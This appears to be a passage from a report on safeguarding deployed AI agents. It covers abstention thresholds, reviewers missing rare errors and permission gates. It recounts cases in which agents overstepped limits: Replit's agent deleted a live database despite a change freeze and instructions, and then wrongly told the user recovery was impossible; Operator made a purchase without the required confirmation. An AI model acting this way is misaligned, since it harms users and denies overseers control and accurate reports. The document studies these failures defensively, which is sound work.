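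$$\frac{W(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 counts the next request as a wrong answer. If that request comes from the same source as the test requests, the probability that the system releases a wrong answer to it is at most α. With 999 test requests and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine wrong answers. The guarantee doesn't require a bell curve or a good risk score. A poor score only makes the system decline more often.

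This is an average over requests and over possible test samples. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter version, which puts an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answers released. Neither version rules out disasters. An overall error rate of 1% could mean a 50% error rate on the 2% of requests that concern refunds. The guarantee also stops holding if customers start asking different kinds of question.

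Counting errors also doesn't limit how bad they are. A company can add up the cost of each error instead, but it must then replace the added 1 with the largest possible loss from a single error. If one error could cost $1 million and the company wants an average loss of at most $1 per request, it needs about a million test requests, even if none of them causes a loss.

### How often human reviewers miss rare errors

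Companies rely heavily on people to catch what automatic checks miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. But people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. In one simulated baggage task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change.

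Under the usual bell-curve model, a shift like this could turn a reviewer who misses 10% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones into one who misses 40% and wrongly flags 1%, with no loss of skill. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Small studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average shift. Immediate feedback on each decision also strengthens the effect, and many workplaces don't provide it.

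If the effect carries over to reviewing model outputs, it changes the best threshold. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of bad outputs when 1% of alarms are real, and 10% when nearly half are. With the filter in the earlier table that flags 1% of good outputs, they would stop 59 failures in 505 hours of review. With the filter that flags 0.01%, they would stop 74 in nine hours, even though that filter catches fewer failures.

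Studies of coding agents also find that human reviewers miss many dangerous commands. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. They blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the company's classifier blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users.

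More careful review works better but still misses many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

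Remedies have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including having people respond more slowly or search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company can at least measure the problem by mixing known failures into its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

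### Which checks would have stopped Replit and Operator

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a program with Replit's agent when the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. Lemkin had told it to show him all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). After the deletion, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). Replit responded by separating development and live databases, improving its recovery tools and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

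The other case involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. In February 2025, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. In his account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator bought eggs for $13.19 from a delivery service where he had a saved credit card. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that Operator had not done so.

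| Check | Replit | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask first | In place, and failed | In place, and failed |
| Filter on actions | Probably, since the command destroyed live data | Probably, since the request was to find eggs and not to buy them |
| Approval that software enforces | Yes, if Lemkin read the request | Yes, if Fowler read the request |
| Narrow permissions | Yes, with no write access to live data | Yes, with no saved card |
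| Way to undo the action | Limited the damage | Only if the shop accepted a cancellation |

In both cases, the safeguard worked only if the model followed it. A rule in a model's instructions changes the probability of an action, whereas a gate enforced by the surrounding software can make the action impossible. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared the two for coding agents. The agents seldom attempted forbidden actions, but the number they completed fell to zero because of the enforced gate.

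Similar failures have continued. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that an agent erased three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. No reviewer could have stepped in after the command started.

### Limits on severity

Permissions and undo functions work even when nobody can predict which run will fail. Suppose a payment agent makes a mistake once in 10,000 runs and each mistake costs $1 million, for an average loss of $100 per run. If the bank refuses any payment above $500, the average loss falls to at most five cents, even though the agent makes mistakes just as often. No single payment can lose more than $500, whatever the distribution of errors.

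The company needs to limit the total that all copies of the agent can pay, as well as the size of each payment. If 1,000 copies share a fault and each makes one wrong payment of $500, the company loses $500,000.

Making actions reversible can also limit the harm from mistakes. A database can keep deleted records for 30 days, and an email system can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them. These measures help only if someone notices the mistake in time and the recovery works, so the company should test its backups by restoring them and deny the agent permission to delete them. Some harm can't be undone, such as when a customer acts on wrong medical advice.

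Confirmation steps work best when they are rare. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. People may read plans more carefully, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. Frequent requests also lead people to turn off the check. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told the software to stop asking about commands. If only 1,000 of a million actions are irreversible, reviewers who are asked about only those could spend ten minutes on each, for a total of 167 hours.
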